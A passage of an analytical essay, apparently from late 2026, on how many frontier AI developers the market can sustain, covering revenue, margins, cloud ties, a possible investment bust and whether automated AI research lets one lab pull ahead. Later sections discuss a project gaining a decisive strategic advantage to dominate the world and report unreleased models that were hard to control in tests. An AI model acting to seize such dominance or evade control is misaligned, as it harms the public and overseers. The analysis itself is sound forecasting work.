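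**Organisation** best explains Google's results, because Google already had the researchers, chips and data. Kourabi and Patel report that its teams bought environments independently of one another, and that Google probably used less than 5% as much compute for post-training Gemini 2.5 Pro as for pretraining it. Semafor similarly reports in *Musk acts fast, but can it last?* that Musk had nearly caught up by 2025, but then lost focus and realised too late that xAI needed a coding product.

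However, dysfunction is easy to find in a company after it has fallen behind. OpenAI stayed close to the front even though it spread its efforts across video, devices, shopping and a social network, and built its main models on GPT-4o for 18 months because it was having trouble with pretraining.

**Luck** includes the timing of releases. The top ECI score rises 14 points a year, so a developer that keeps up with the frontier but releases a model every four months will be almost five points behind just before each release. Google looked like a failure in May and led about five months later, which suggests that the order of the top three is partly chance. Luck is a poor explanation for Meta's position, because Meta has had many chances since 2023 and has never led.

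### How much data and talent reduce the number

The entry formula from earlier, n = √(S/F), roughly estimates how these inputs affect the number of developers. If data adds 2.5% to a developer's fixed cost, the number falls by about 1%, and even a 10% increase lowers it by only about 5%.

Staff costs matter more. If staff make up 29% to 49% of development cost, as Cottier and colleagues estimate, the market has room for 16% to 29% fewer developers than it would if compute were the only cost, or three or four instead of five. The effect is smaller if the staff share has fallen as far as Anthropic's spending suggests.

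The formula assumes that a company can get a working team by paying for one, and Meta's record makes that doubtful. Five American companies had at least 0.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but only three are in the leading group. Talent and organisation might have kept out the other two, Meta and SpaceXAI, but two is an upper limit because both also had less computing power than the leaders. There is no comparable case of a company with enough chips and a good team that failed for lack of data.

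Neither data nor talent seems to keep many companies out of the group a few months behind the frontier. Moonshot, which can buy data from American suppliers and learn from the leaders' models, took only about a year to join that group.

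## Revenue, prices and ties to cloud companies

Developers a few months behind the frontier earn surprisingly little. Epoch AI estimates that the combined AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms is about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. At the two American companies' latest rate of sales, that would be about $13 billion a year for all six firms. Developers use revenue to buy the next generation of chips, so those with less revenue can end up with less capable models.

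### The revenue loop

A developer with more revenue can buy more computing power, train a better model and win more customers. If nothing interrupted this loop, the developer that earned the most would pull further ahead every year.

The table gives annualised revenue in 2026, which is the revenue of a recent period scaled up to a full year.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start of January | $9 billion | – |
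| End of March | $30 billion | – |
| May | about $45 billion | – |
| End of September | $71 billion | about $50 billion |
| End of October | $81 billion | – |
| End of November | – | about $50 billion |

Anthropic's figures up to May come from Epoch AI, and the later ones come from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. OpenAI's figures come from Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026), which reports that the company finished November about 20% below its forecast.

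OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently. In September, investors had heard that OpenAI's revenue was $70 billion, $20 billion more than the later figure of $50 billion. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) reports that the higher figure included its partners' share. Anthropic treats the cut that cloud resellers take as a marketing cost, so its revenue seems to include that cut. Partner fees and marketing together came to about 19% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Subtracting all of both would leave Anthropic with about $66 billion, still well above OpenAI's $50 billion.

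How strongly the loop works depends on how much revenue each extra dollar of compute brings in. Anthropic's accounts give a rough answer.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third | about $17 billion | nearly $10 billion | about $1.70 |

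Anthropic's revenue rose by about $3 for every extra dollar it spent on compute between the first and second quarters, but by only about $1.20 between the second and third. Part of the drop is temporary, because Anthropic was paying extra for short-term capacity and some of its new chips may not have been generating revenue yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mostly blames a summer in which users disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's were impressive. On this account, revenue rose less per extra dollar because more compute didn't reliably produce a model that customers preferred.

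The loop has also failed to keep a leader ahead before. In September 2023 GPT-4 was far ahead and OpenAI had most of the market. Fourteen months later, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4. In the first half of 2025 Anthropic's revenue was $1.16 billion, a small fraction of OpenAI's. By the second quarter of 2026 its revenue was higher than OpenAI's, although it had started the year with less computing power.

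### Why customers don't stay

Some of the best evidence on switching comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to many companies' models. Freedom Bunker reproduces figures that the Wall Street Journal compiled from OpenRouter's data. In those figures, OpenAI's share of combined business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% in the weeks after GPT-6 came out in September. It has since fallen to the mid-30s.

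OpenRouter's users have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so these swings are probably larger than those in the whole market. OpenAI's total revenue, for example, stayed flat while its OpenRouter share fell by about 40%. But large customers can leave too. Five customers provided roughly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, and many customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time.

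Customers can also use several models at once. One early tester of GPT-6.2 recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for coding, but loved OpenAI's feature for operating a computer. A customer who agrees might well pay both companies. A developer that improves its coding model then wins only that customer's coding work, so its revenue rises less than it would if each customer picked a single supplier.

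Price cuts also weaken the loop, because they win customers but leave less money per customer for compute. OpenAI cut prices aggressively in 2026, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* attributes the company's recovery in the third quarter to those cuts and to new models and agents. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports adjusted figures showing that OpenAI still lost $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue that quarter.

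Open-weight models limit what anyone can charge for tasks those models do well. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, says they also lower the cost of entering the market and make customers less dependent on a few suppliers. Chinese developers make the strongest open-weight models, but American customers who want a domestic one can now use Ergo, which Amazon released in December 2026.

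### Falling prices and rising margins

The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* tracks the quality-adjusted price of language models. Its index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, so the price of a given capability roughly halved each year. Prices fell in every segment, including coding and agents.

Falling prices don't necessarily reduce customers' bills, because an agent uses far more tokens per task than a chatbot does. This extra use matters as much to the revenue loop as price does. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year when the price of a given capability was falling.

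The OECD also counted 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. The number on what it calls the AI Economic Frontier rose from two to eight in three years. A developer is on this frontier if no other developer offers the same quality for less, so the eight can include makers of cheap, mediocre models, who are not frontier developers in the sense used here. The brief's finding that developers stay on this frontier for only a few months is more informative, since it suggests that a good product doesn't protect its maker for long.

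Falling prices haven't kept margins low, at least at Anthropic. Tom's Hardware calculates what the company had left from each dollar of revenue.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| After the cost of serving customers | 12 cents | 85 cents |
| After partner fees and marketing as well | 2 cents | 66 cents |

These margins suggest that developers no longer undercut one another until prices barely cover the cost of serving users, as they broadly did in 2024. In the milder Cournot competition described earlier, a firm's margin equals its share of the market. Anthropic earned 63% of its and OpenAI's combined revenue in the third quarter, and had a smaller share of the whole market, so under Cournot competition its margin would be below 63%. Its actual margin was somewhat above 63%.

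The margins may be high because customers see more difference between models than leaderboard votes suggested. A shortage of chips could also explain them. Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, and a company that can't serve everyone has little reason to cut its prices. If the shortage is the main cause, margins will shrink when the chips arrive. Anthropic warns investors that new hardware may arrive before the revenue to pay for it. In the models of market entry, lower margins leave room for fewer developers, so even if more chips made compute easier to get, developers could struggle to earn enough to pay for it.

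After research and other costs, Anthropic had an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion for the half-year, or 10% of revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The adjustment excludes share-based pay and a $72.4 billion charge, which was mostly an accounting effect of Anthropic's rising value on notes that convert into shares. OpenAI's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was −109%.

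### Paying for training before it earns anything

Anthropic books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. A developer that does this and wants to quadruple its compute every year has to sign contracts today for four to eight times what it now uses (4¹ to 4^1.5). Few companies could pay for that out of current revenue. Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an estimated $103 billion a year once fully delivered, more than twice its annualised second-quarter revenue.

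Investors cover the gap, so their mood affects how many developers can compete. By its October filing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year. It therefore didn't need to go public to pay its current bills, but it has promised to spend about $900 billion, with $452 billion due by the end of 2030. The November share offering added $81 billion towards that spending, and AMD, Broadcom, Google and other investors planned to put in another $26 billion.

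OpenAI is finding it harder to raise money. It had to lower its valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, it has put off going public until 2027, and in early December it was still struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion, which would last nearly three years at that rate. However, OpenAI plans to spend much more on compute. Anthropic's shares were meanwhile trading 45% above their offer price, so it could probably raise more.

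Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory depend much less on the loop, because their parent companies can pay for chips out of advertising profits. This support lets a laboratory survive mistakes that would ruin an independent company. Meta has never led the field but still has about as much compute as Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

A subsidised developer also takes revenue away from developers that depend on sales. Meta gave away its Llama models because it earned money from advertising, and Korinek and Vipra observe that competition had in effect pushed the price of models like these to zero. Parent companies can therefore keep their own laboratories in the market and make it harder for other developers to stay.

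Of the three developers in the leading group, only Anthropic comes close to covering its costs with revenue from its models. OpenAI spends about twice what it earns, and Google can draw on Alphabet's profits whether or not Gemini covers its own costs. The group has three members largely because investors are willing to fund OpenAI and Alphabet is willing to fund Gemini.

### Cloud companies as investors, suppliers and rivals

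A vertically integrated company operates at several stages of production. Google makes AI chips, rents out data centres, develops Gemini and builds it into products such as Search. Google also owns part of Anthropic and sells computing power to the company. Amazon is in a similar position, with its own chips and models and a stake in Anthropic. Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI by 2024.

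Korinek and Vipra's two main concerns about competition in AI are vertical integration and the risk that the market tips towards a single firm. The OECD describes how an integrated company could harm competition by favouring its own models on its cloud, bundling them with software that customers already use, or giving only chosen firms access to the best models. Customers might benefit from falling prices for years while their alternatives disappeared.

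In *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, Sharma (2026) explains that cloud companies invest in AI developers, which spend much of the money on cloud services. The cloud companies record this spending as revenue, and they also record a profit when their stakes rise in value. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and Alphabet, Google's parent, reported about $28.7 billion in similar gains. Sharma cites a staff report by the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, which found that such deals tie promising developers to the companies they might otherwise displace.

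But these ties also give a cloud company good reasons to keep a rival developer in business. If Google cut Anthropic off, it would lose a large customer and reduce the value of its own stake. Some of Anthropic's customers would switch to Gemini, but many would go to OpenAI, so Google would bear the whole loss from weakening Anthropic and get only part of the benefit.

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom own shares in Anthropic, and chip suppliers like these would have less bargaining power if only two or three companies bought AI chips. OpenAI has made similar arrangements with several suppliers, including Google and, since 2026, Amazon.

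The cloud companies also cannot take Anthropic over by voting, so their power over it as suppliers comes from their contracts and chips. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, explains that the company's business partners mainly hold shares without votes, while a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

This protection depends on having several developers and several suppliers. If OpenAI dropped out, most customers who left Anthropic would have to go to Google, so Google would gain much more from cutting Anthropic off. In a severe chip shortage, a supplier would also lose less revenue by refusing a rival, because another buyer would take the capacity. Vertical integration seems to support the current number of developers, but it could speed up a decline that began for some other reason.

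The OECD similarly finds that models have improved, prices have fallen and the lead has changed hands repeatedly, but it expects the structural risks to grow because so few companies control chips, cloud services and data. Several years of prices and rankings support those findings. The OECD's forecast of growing risks draws partly on what happened in search and social media, which had strong network effects. The evidence for an equally strong effect in AI models is weak so far.

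### What a fall in investment would do

In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, compares the AI boom with the building of America's railroads. He warns that a similar bust could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

*Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* (Kshirsagar, 2025) describes how financiers such as J.P. Morgan combined bankrupt railroads after the financial panic of 1873. By the early 1900s, seven groups controlled two thirds of American track. Investment in AI is on a comparable scale to investment in the railroads. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* cites an estimate that American spending on AI data centres will average 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, compared with 2.24% for railroads between 1870 and 1890.

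However, the railroads took about 30 years to reach that level of concentration, and Fortune (2026) counts three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, so a single crash in AI might not have such a large effect. Buyers of bankrupt railroads also got track that lasted for decades, much longer than AI chips last.

That difference weakens the hope that a bust would give newcomers cheap computing power. If chips lose 28% of their value each year, a three-year-old chip is worth about 37% of its original price. In *After the Bubble Bursts*, Krugman expects a painfully slow recovery from an AI bust, with unemployment staying high for several years. If investors also took three years to return, much of the cheap hardware would be out of date before a new company could raise the money to use it.

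There might not be many spare chips. The economics publication EconoFact distinguishes a financial bubble, in which share prices rise far above what the assets are worth, from a construction bubble, in which companies build more than anyone needs. Only overbuilding leaves spare capacity straight away. Chips are scarce in late 2026, so a fall in share prices alone would make borrowing harder but wouldn't make compute much cheaper, at least until customers cut back too.

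Companies that borrow money to buy chips and rent them out would probably fail first. The Common Dreams opinion article *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?* cites economist Dean Baker's report that CoreWeave was paying 16% on long-term debt. If CoreWeave went bankrupt, its creditors would still want to rent out the chips, and developers with cash could rent them cheaply.

Anthropic would be one of those developers. If its revenue levelled off at $81 billion a year, it would have about $66 billion a year left after partner fees and marketing. Its commitments come to about $71 billion in the year from October 2026, then average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. With more than $210 billion in the bank, it could cover the shortfall through 2030. If its revenue halved, the money would run out in about three years. Both estimates leave out salaries, which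 would use up the money sooner, but Anthropic could also cancel some of its contracts.

*Of Miracles and Moats*, from the investor newsletter Not Boring, describes a scenario in which competition slows Anthropic's growth until its compute commitments force it to sell itself to a company such as Amazon or Apple. On these figures, that would require either several years without growth or a large fall in revenue.

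OpenAI is more exposed. Freedom Bunker cites an estimate that it will spend about $750 billion on compute by the end of the decade. That averages more than $180 billion a year, over three times its current revenue. If investors stopped funding it, OpenAI would have to renegotiate with its suppliers, shrink its research or find a buyer.

A bust would also hurt the likely buyers of independent developers. By November the shares of the largest data-centre owners had fallen 27% from their peak, according to Krugman, and the cost of insuring AI companies' bonds had risen sharply. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft would keep earning money from their older businesses, which independent developers don't have. Wheeler's argument is strongest in this case, because a bust would put independent developers under pressure to sell while a few large companies could still afford to buy them.

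Developers behind the frontier need less money, and existing open-weight models would remain available even if the companies that trained them failed. Kshirsagar suggests that these models could remain useful after a bust, as railroad track did after earlier ones. But Chinese developers might lose funding too, since an index of China's AI and chip companies had already fallen 40% in under four months by late October. A deep bust would probably reduce the leading group from three developers to two, with Google the most likely to remain. The number within six months of the leaders could rise or fall, because some followers might lose their funding, while a slowdown at the front would help those that kept it.

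## Whether automated AI research makes a lead grow

Automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI systems, could leave only one of the three leading developers at the frontier. The developer with the best model could run thousands of copies of it to do research. Those copies would build a better model, which would do better research, and the lead would keep growing. Whether this happens depends on how quickly research accelerates and how much of the leader's progress reaches its rivals.

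### A lead in months and a lead in capability

Suppose the leader's capability doubles every six months and a follower makes the same progress half a year later. The leader is then always twice as capable as the follower. More generally, if capability grows as e^(gt) and the follower is L years behind, the ratio between them is

e^(gt) / e^(g(t − L)) = e^(gL),

which doesn't change over time. Under steady exponential growth, a fixed lag means a fixed ratio, however fast the growth is.

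If better AI speeds up research, growth accelerates. A simple curve with this property is 1/(T − t), where t is the date in years and T is the date at which the curve reaches infinity. Nothing real does that, so the curve can only describe the period before chips, electricity or something else stops the acceleration. A follower half a year behind has a capability of 1/(T − t + 0.5), and the ratio is

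1 + 0.5/(T − t).

The second column of the table uses this formula. In the third and fourth, the follower copies the leader, so it always has what the leader had a short time earlier. This delay is a month in the third column. In the fourth, it shrinks as research speeds up and is always half the time left before T.

| Time before T | No copying, half a year behind | Copying takes one month | Copying speeds up too |
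|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.25 | 1.04 | 1.5 |
| 1 year | 1.5 | 1.08 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 years (5 weeks) | 6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 years (4 days) | 51 | 9.3 | 1.5 |

The follower in the second column reaches every level exactly half a year after the leader, but the leader's advantage grows because it comes to make far more progress in half a year. This advantage is therefore temporary unless the leader can use that half year to stop the follower.

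Copying helps a lot at first, but even a fixed one-month delay eventually lets the ratio grow. The ratio stays constant only if copying accelerates as fast as research does. Parts of copying might speed up that much, because AI systems could figure out how a rival's method works. But a follower also has to wait for a release, collect outputs and train its own model, and those steps may not get ten times faster when research does.

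### When software progress feeds on itself

The curve 1/(T − t) assumes acceleration, which diminishing returns could prevent. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson examine whether better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating after AI has taken over the research, even with a fixed number of chips.

Whether automated AI research makes a lead grow depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If r is above 1, this extra effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last.

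The table shows a simple version in which the first doubling takes six months. The last column applies to a follower that stays a fixed time behind and copies nothing.

| r | First three doublings, in months | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24 | shrinks towards 1 |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6 | stays the same |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8 | grows slowly at first |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3 | grows quickly |

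With r = 2, software improves as 1/(T − t)², so each ratio is the square of the one in the earlier table. A leader half a year ahead is 2.25 times as capable as the follower one year before T and 36 times as capable five weeks before T. With r below 1, the lead erodes even if the follower learns nothing from the leader.

To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Image recognition doubled in efficiency about every 15 months, and translation systems did so every four to six. For language models they use a doubling time of six months. This falls between Ho and colleagues' finding that the training compute needed to reach a given performance halved every eight months and an estimate that the cost of running a model halved every 3.6 months. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown,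 which would put r above 1.

But they measure research effort by the number of researchers, and developers' computing power for experiments was also growing. If the extra experiments produced much of the progress, researchers produced less of it, and r would be lower once the number of chips stopped growing.

Computing power is also the main obstacle Eth and Davidson discuss. A million automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would still have to share them for experiments, and each new generation of models could take months to train. Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs. That may not be enough if the benefits of the most valuable ideas appear only at large scale, as experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest.

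OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have roughly similar amounts of computing power, so each could run a similar number of AI researchers and experiments. Followers such as Z.ai have far less computing power. If chips limit automated research, it should widen the gap between the leading group and the followers well before it lets one leader get far ahead of the other two.

### Kokotajlo's argument and its withdrawal

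*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that even a gradual acceleration could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Many people expect a gradual acceleration to leave several projects in competition. Kokotajlo accepted the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast of something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still gave a chance of at least 30% that one project would gain such an advantage.

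The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo thinks a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. By the same reasoning, if AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should be enough. A project could keep such a lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using the ones others publish. Leaks might not stop it, because spying depends on people and institutions that AI won't speed up tenfold. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

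In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has made 90 discoveries that its rival lacks. If the rival makes 30 a year, it is three years behind. If the rival's pace rises tenfold, it can make those 90 discoveries in less than four months, and the leader would need a lead of 900 to stay three years ahead.

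The leader can stay the same amount of time ahead if every project relies only on its own discoveries. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the time gap stays at three seconds. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, however, the time gap shrinks sharply, as if a strong wind were pushing both cars.

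A reader then asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in discoveries after all, and Kokotajlo conceded that this might be the better model. The arithmetic in Kokotajlo's correction is still right, but the withdrawal also relied on an open research culture that has weakened since 2019, so less of the leaders' progress now helps everyone equally.

Christiano accepted that a major world power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. His economic reason was that AI would by then be a large part of the economy, so a project with more computing power than everyone else combined would need a large fraction of the world's spending. Such a project would be more like a coalition of states than a company. If research had such large economies of scale that a much smaller project could pull away, investors could earn far more by combining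 projects than by spreading their money over many, and not combining them would be an enormous market failure.

Such a failure is possible, because investors can't easily tell which developer will win and competition authorities might block a merger of the leaders. But capital has already concentrated a good deal. OpenAI alone used about 11% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025, so the idea of a small project outpacing a vast economy is out of date.

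Kokotajlo withdrew the original argument but still thought that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 28% of the computing power of the five largest American developers, and Google DeepMind had about 26%. Both shares are close to 30%, but it is hard to see how both companies could be on course to dominate. The leader's size relative to the next developer seems more important than its share of the total.

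### When an early lead compounds

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for RAND, models a leading and a following economy after AI has become able to replace human workers. The model tracks how far the leader is ahead in the quality of its technology (x) and in how widely it uses AI (z). Both gaps are logarithms of ratios, so a gap of 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much. When neither a shortage of hardware nor the initial head start matters, they change as follows:

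change in x per year = a·x + β·z

change in z per year = ρ·x + d·z

If a is negative, the follower tends to catch up in technology, and if a is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it. The table lists the other letters and the ranges Sytsma tried.

| Parameter | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| a | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
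| d | Effect of the deployment gap on its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| β | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| Head start | Time for which the leader has an outside advantage | 3 to 24 months |

If a and d are both negative, the lead erodes when a × d is greater than β × ρ and compounds when a × d is smaller. For example, if a and d are both −0.2, a × d is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though technology keeps spreading to the follower.

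In the full model, a shortage of hardware can hold back the use of AI, but a richer leader can also buy more hardware. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with parameters drawn at random from the ranges. The follower caught up in about a fifth of them, and the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in about half.

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up. When investment could adjust quickly, the share of runs with a hundredfold gap rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a two-year one. In this model, whether a lead compounds depends on the strength of the feedback, and a larger lead mainly makes the gap become extreme sooner.

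Nearly all the extreme outcomes came from technology that improves itself. The parameter a was positive in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Given its range, a should have been positive in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. Of those, 1,942 reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 82 of the other 1,500 or so.

These frequencies depend heavily on the chosen ranges, so they are not probabilities for the real world. Because *a* is drawn uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, it is positive in 62.5% of draws. The ranges for β and ρ also favour divergence. At the midpoints of those ranges, β × ρ is 0.25, while *a* × *d* can't exceed 0.108 when *a* and *d* are both negative.

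Sytsma set the upper limit for a by using Eth and Davidson's work. Software progress of 1.4 a year (in logarithms) speeds up fourfold, half of that progress counts towards technology, and a quarter of the extra progress remains a lasting advantage:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5.

This calculation assumes that only the leader has automated its research. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all automate theirs within a few months of each other, the advantage of any one of them is much smaller. Competing companies also buy chips from the same suppliers, hire one another's staff and learn from one another's products more easily than rival economies do. Sytsma's conditions are useful for deciding what to measure, but the simulations are little help in predicting whether one company will pull ahead of two others.

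### Selling the model that does the research

A developer that sells access to its best model also lets competitors use that model for AI research. Suppose a leader spends two years building three models, using each to help build the next, and then sells access to the third. A follower can pay for access and use the third model to build a fourth. The follower benefits from all three models without having paid to develop the first two, and if it has enough chips, it might even finish the fourth before the leader does.

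On this route, the follower uses the leader's model to write code, design experiments and look for better algorithms, rather than training on its answers as in distillation. A leader could forbid this in its terms of use, but it would have trouble telling a rival's research from ordinary software engineering. It could also limit each customer's usage, since large-scale automated research needs a lot of computing power.

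The surest defence against this is to keep the best model inside the company, though it could still be stolen. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic was heavily using an unreleased model for coding, agent work and generating data, and had no plans to release it. Anthropic said that it routinely trains exploratory models for internal use, and that this model's improvement was smaller than the earlier jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

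By November the gap may have been larger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use because the models had been hard to control in tests. Although their reason was safety, this would affect competition in the same way as withholding the models to hold back rivals.

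If a leader keeps each model internal for six months, followers that depend on buying access do their research with tools at least six months out of date. This puts them behind by a constant factor if growth is steady, but accelerating growth moves them from the third column of the first table towards the second.

A developer that holds back its models loses revenue it needs to buy chips. In 2019 Kokotajlo answered this objection by pointing to DeepMind, which had survived for years on its parent company's money while losing about a billion dollars a year. The sums are now much larger. Without any revenue, Anthropic's cash of more than $210 billion would cover its computing commitments for a little over two years. But a developer can keep much of its revenue by selling a weaker model, or products that use its best model without giving customers direct access to it. Mills reports that some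 people see this as a solution to the safety problem.

### What 2026 shows about automated research

Developers have automated much of the routine work. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports that by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling every month. Both figures measure how much developers use AI, which can rise much faster than progress.

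The best evidence on progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

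The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Part of Anthropic's acceleration may therefore come from catching up with its rivals. Most of the tests also have clear answers, which makes them easier for AI than much of real research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says the acceleration is obvious only when the data include internal models. With public models alone, progress could look steady apart from a single jump at Mythos.

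Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but progress became less than twice as fast. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, or experiments may have become the bottleneck, as sceptics of a software explosion would expect. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion, so outsiders can't check it.

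Anthropic's redactions to an outside assessment of its research are evidence about how ideas will spread. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid accelerating other developers. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the details could show others how to go faster. If the methods for automating research stay secret, followers will have to work them out for themselves.

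OpenAI seems to be accelerating too. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* tracks its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since fallen below 0.8. METR calculated from these data in November 2026 that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

That number overstates the effect of automation. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI made most of its progress through reasoning and other later training. The comparison therefore starts from an unusually slow period. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI attributes the faster improvement mainly to long-term investment in research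 and compute, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam is more sceptical about automation itself, arguing that real work inside OpenAI and Google is messier than benchmarks and that AI can handle only much shorter tasks there than on benchmarks. Between June and October, the length of internal task that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than well-known forecasts had predicted. This doesn't contradict METR's finding that research has sped up, but it weakens forecasts that AI will soon do the research without people.

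### Whether the gaps have widened

Leads within the leading group haven't grown in any lasting way. First place changed hands twice in the autumn of 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still have similar scores. If automation had already given one of them a decisive research advantage, the order should have become more stable. There is also evidence of faster progress at both OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that they are automating research at about the same time. No comparable assessment exists for Google, so it could be falling behind in ways that its public models don't yet show.

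Followers may have fallen further behind. Open-weight models' lag on the ECI grew by about a month between October 2025 and early 2026, but the scores are too uncertain for such a small change to establish a trend. The gap in points was larger than the lag in months suggests. This could be because leaders are accelerating, or because of one large jump such as Mythos Preview.

A follower's lag can also stay the same in months while the gap in capability grows. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a follower five months behind is about six points below the leader. If the whole frontier moved twice as fast, the same lag would mean about 12 points. A census that counts every developer within six months of the leader would still include this follower, even though its models had become much weaker relative to the leader's.

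## How far governments and companies can change the number

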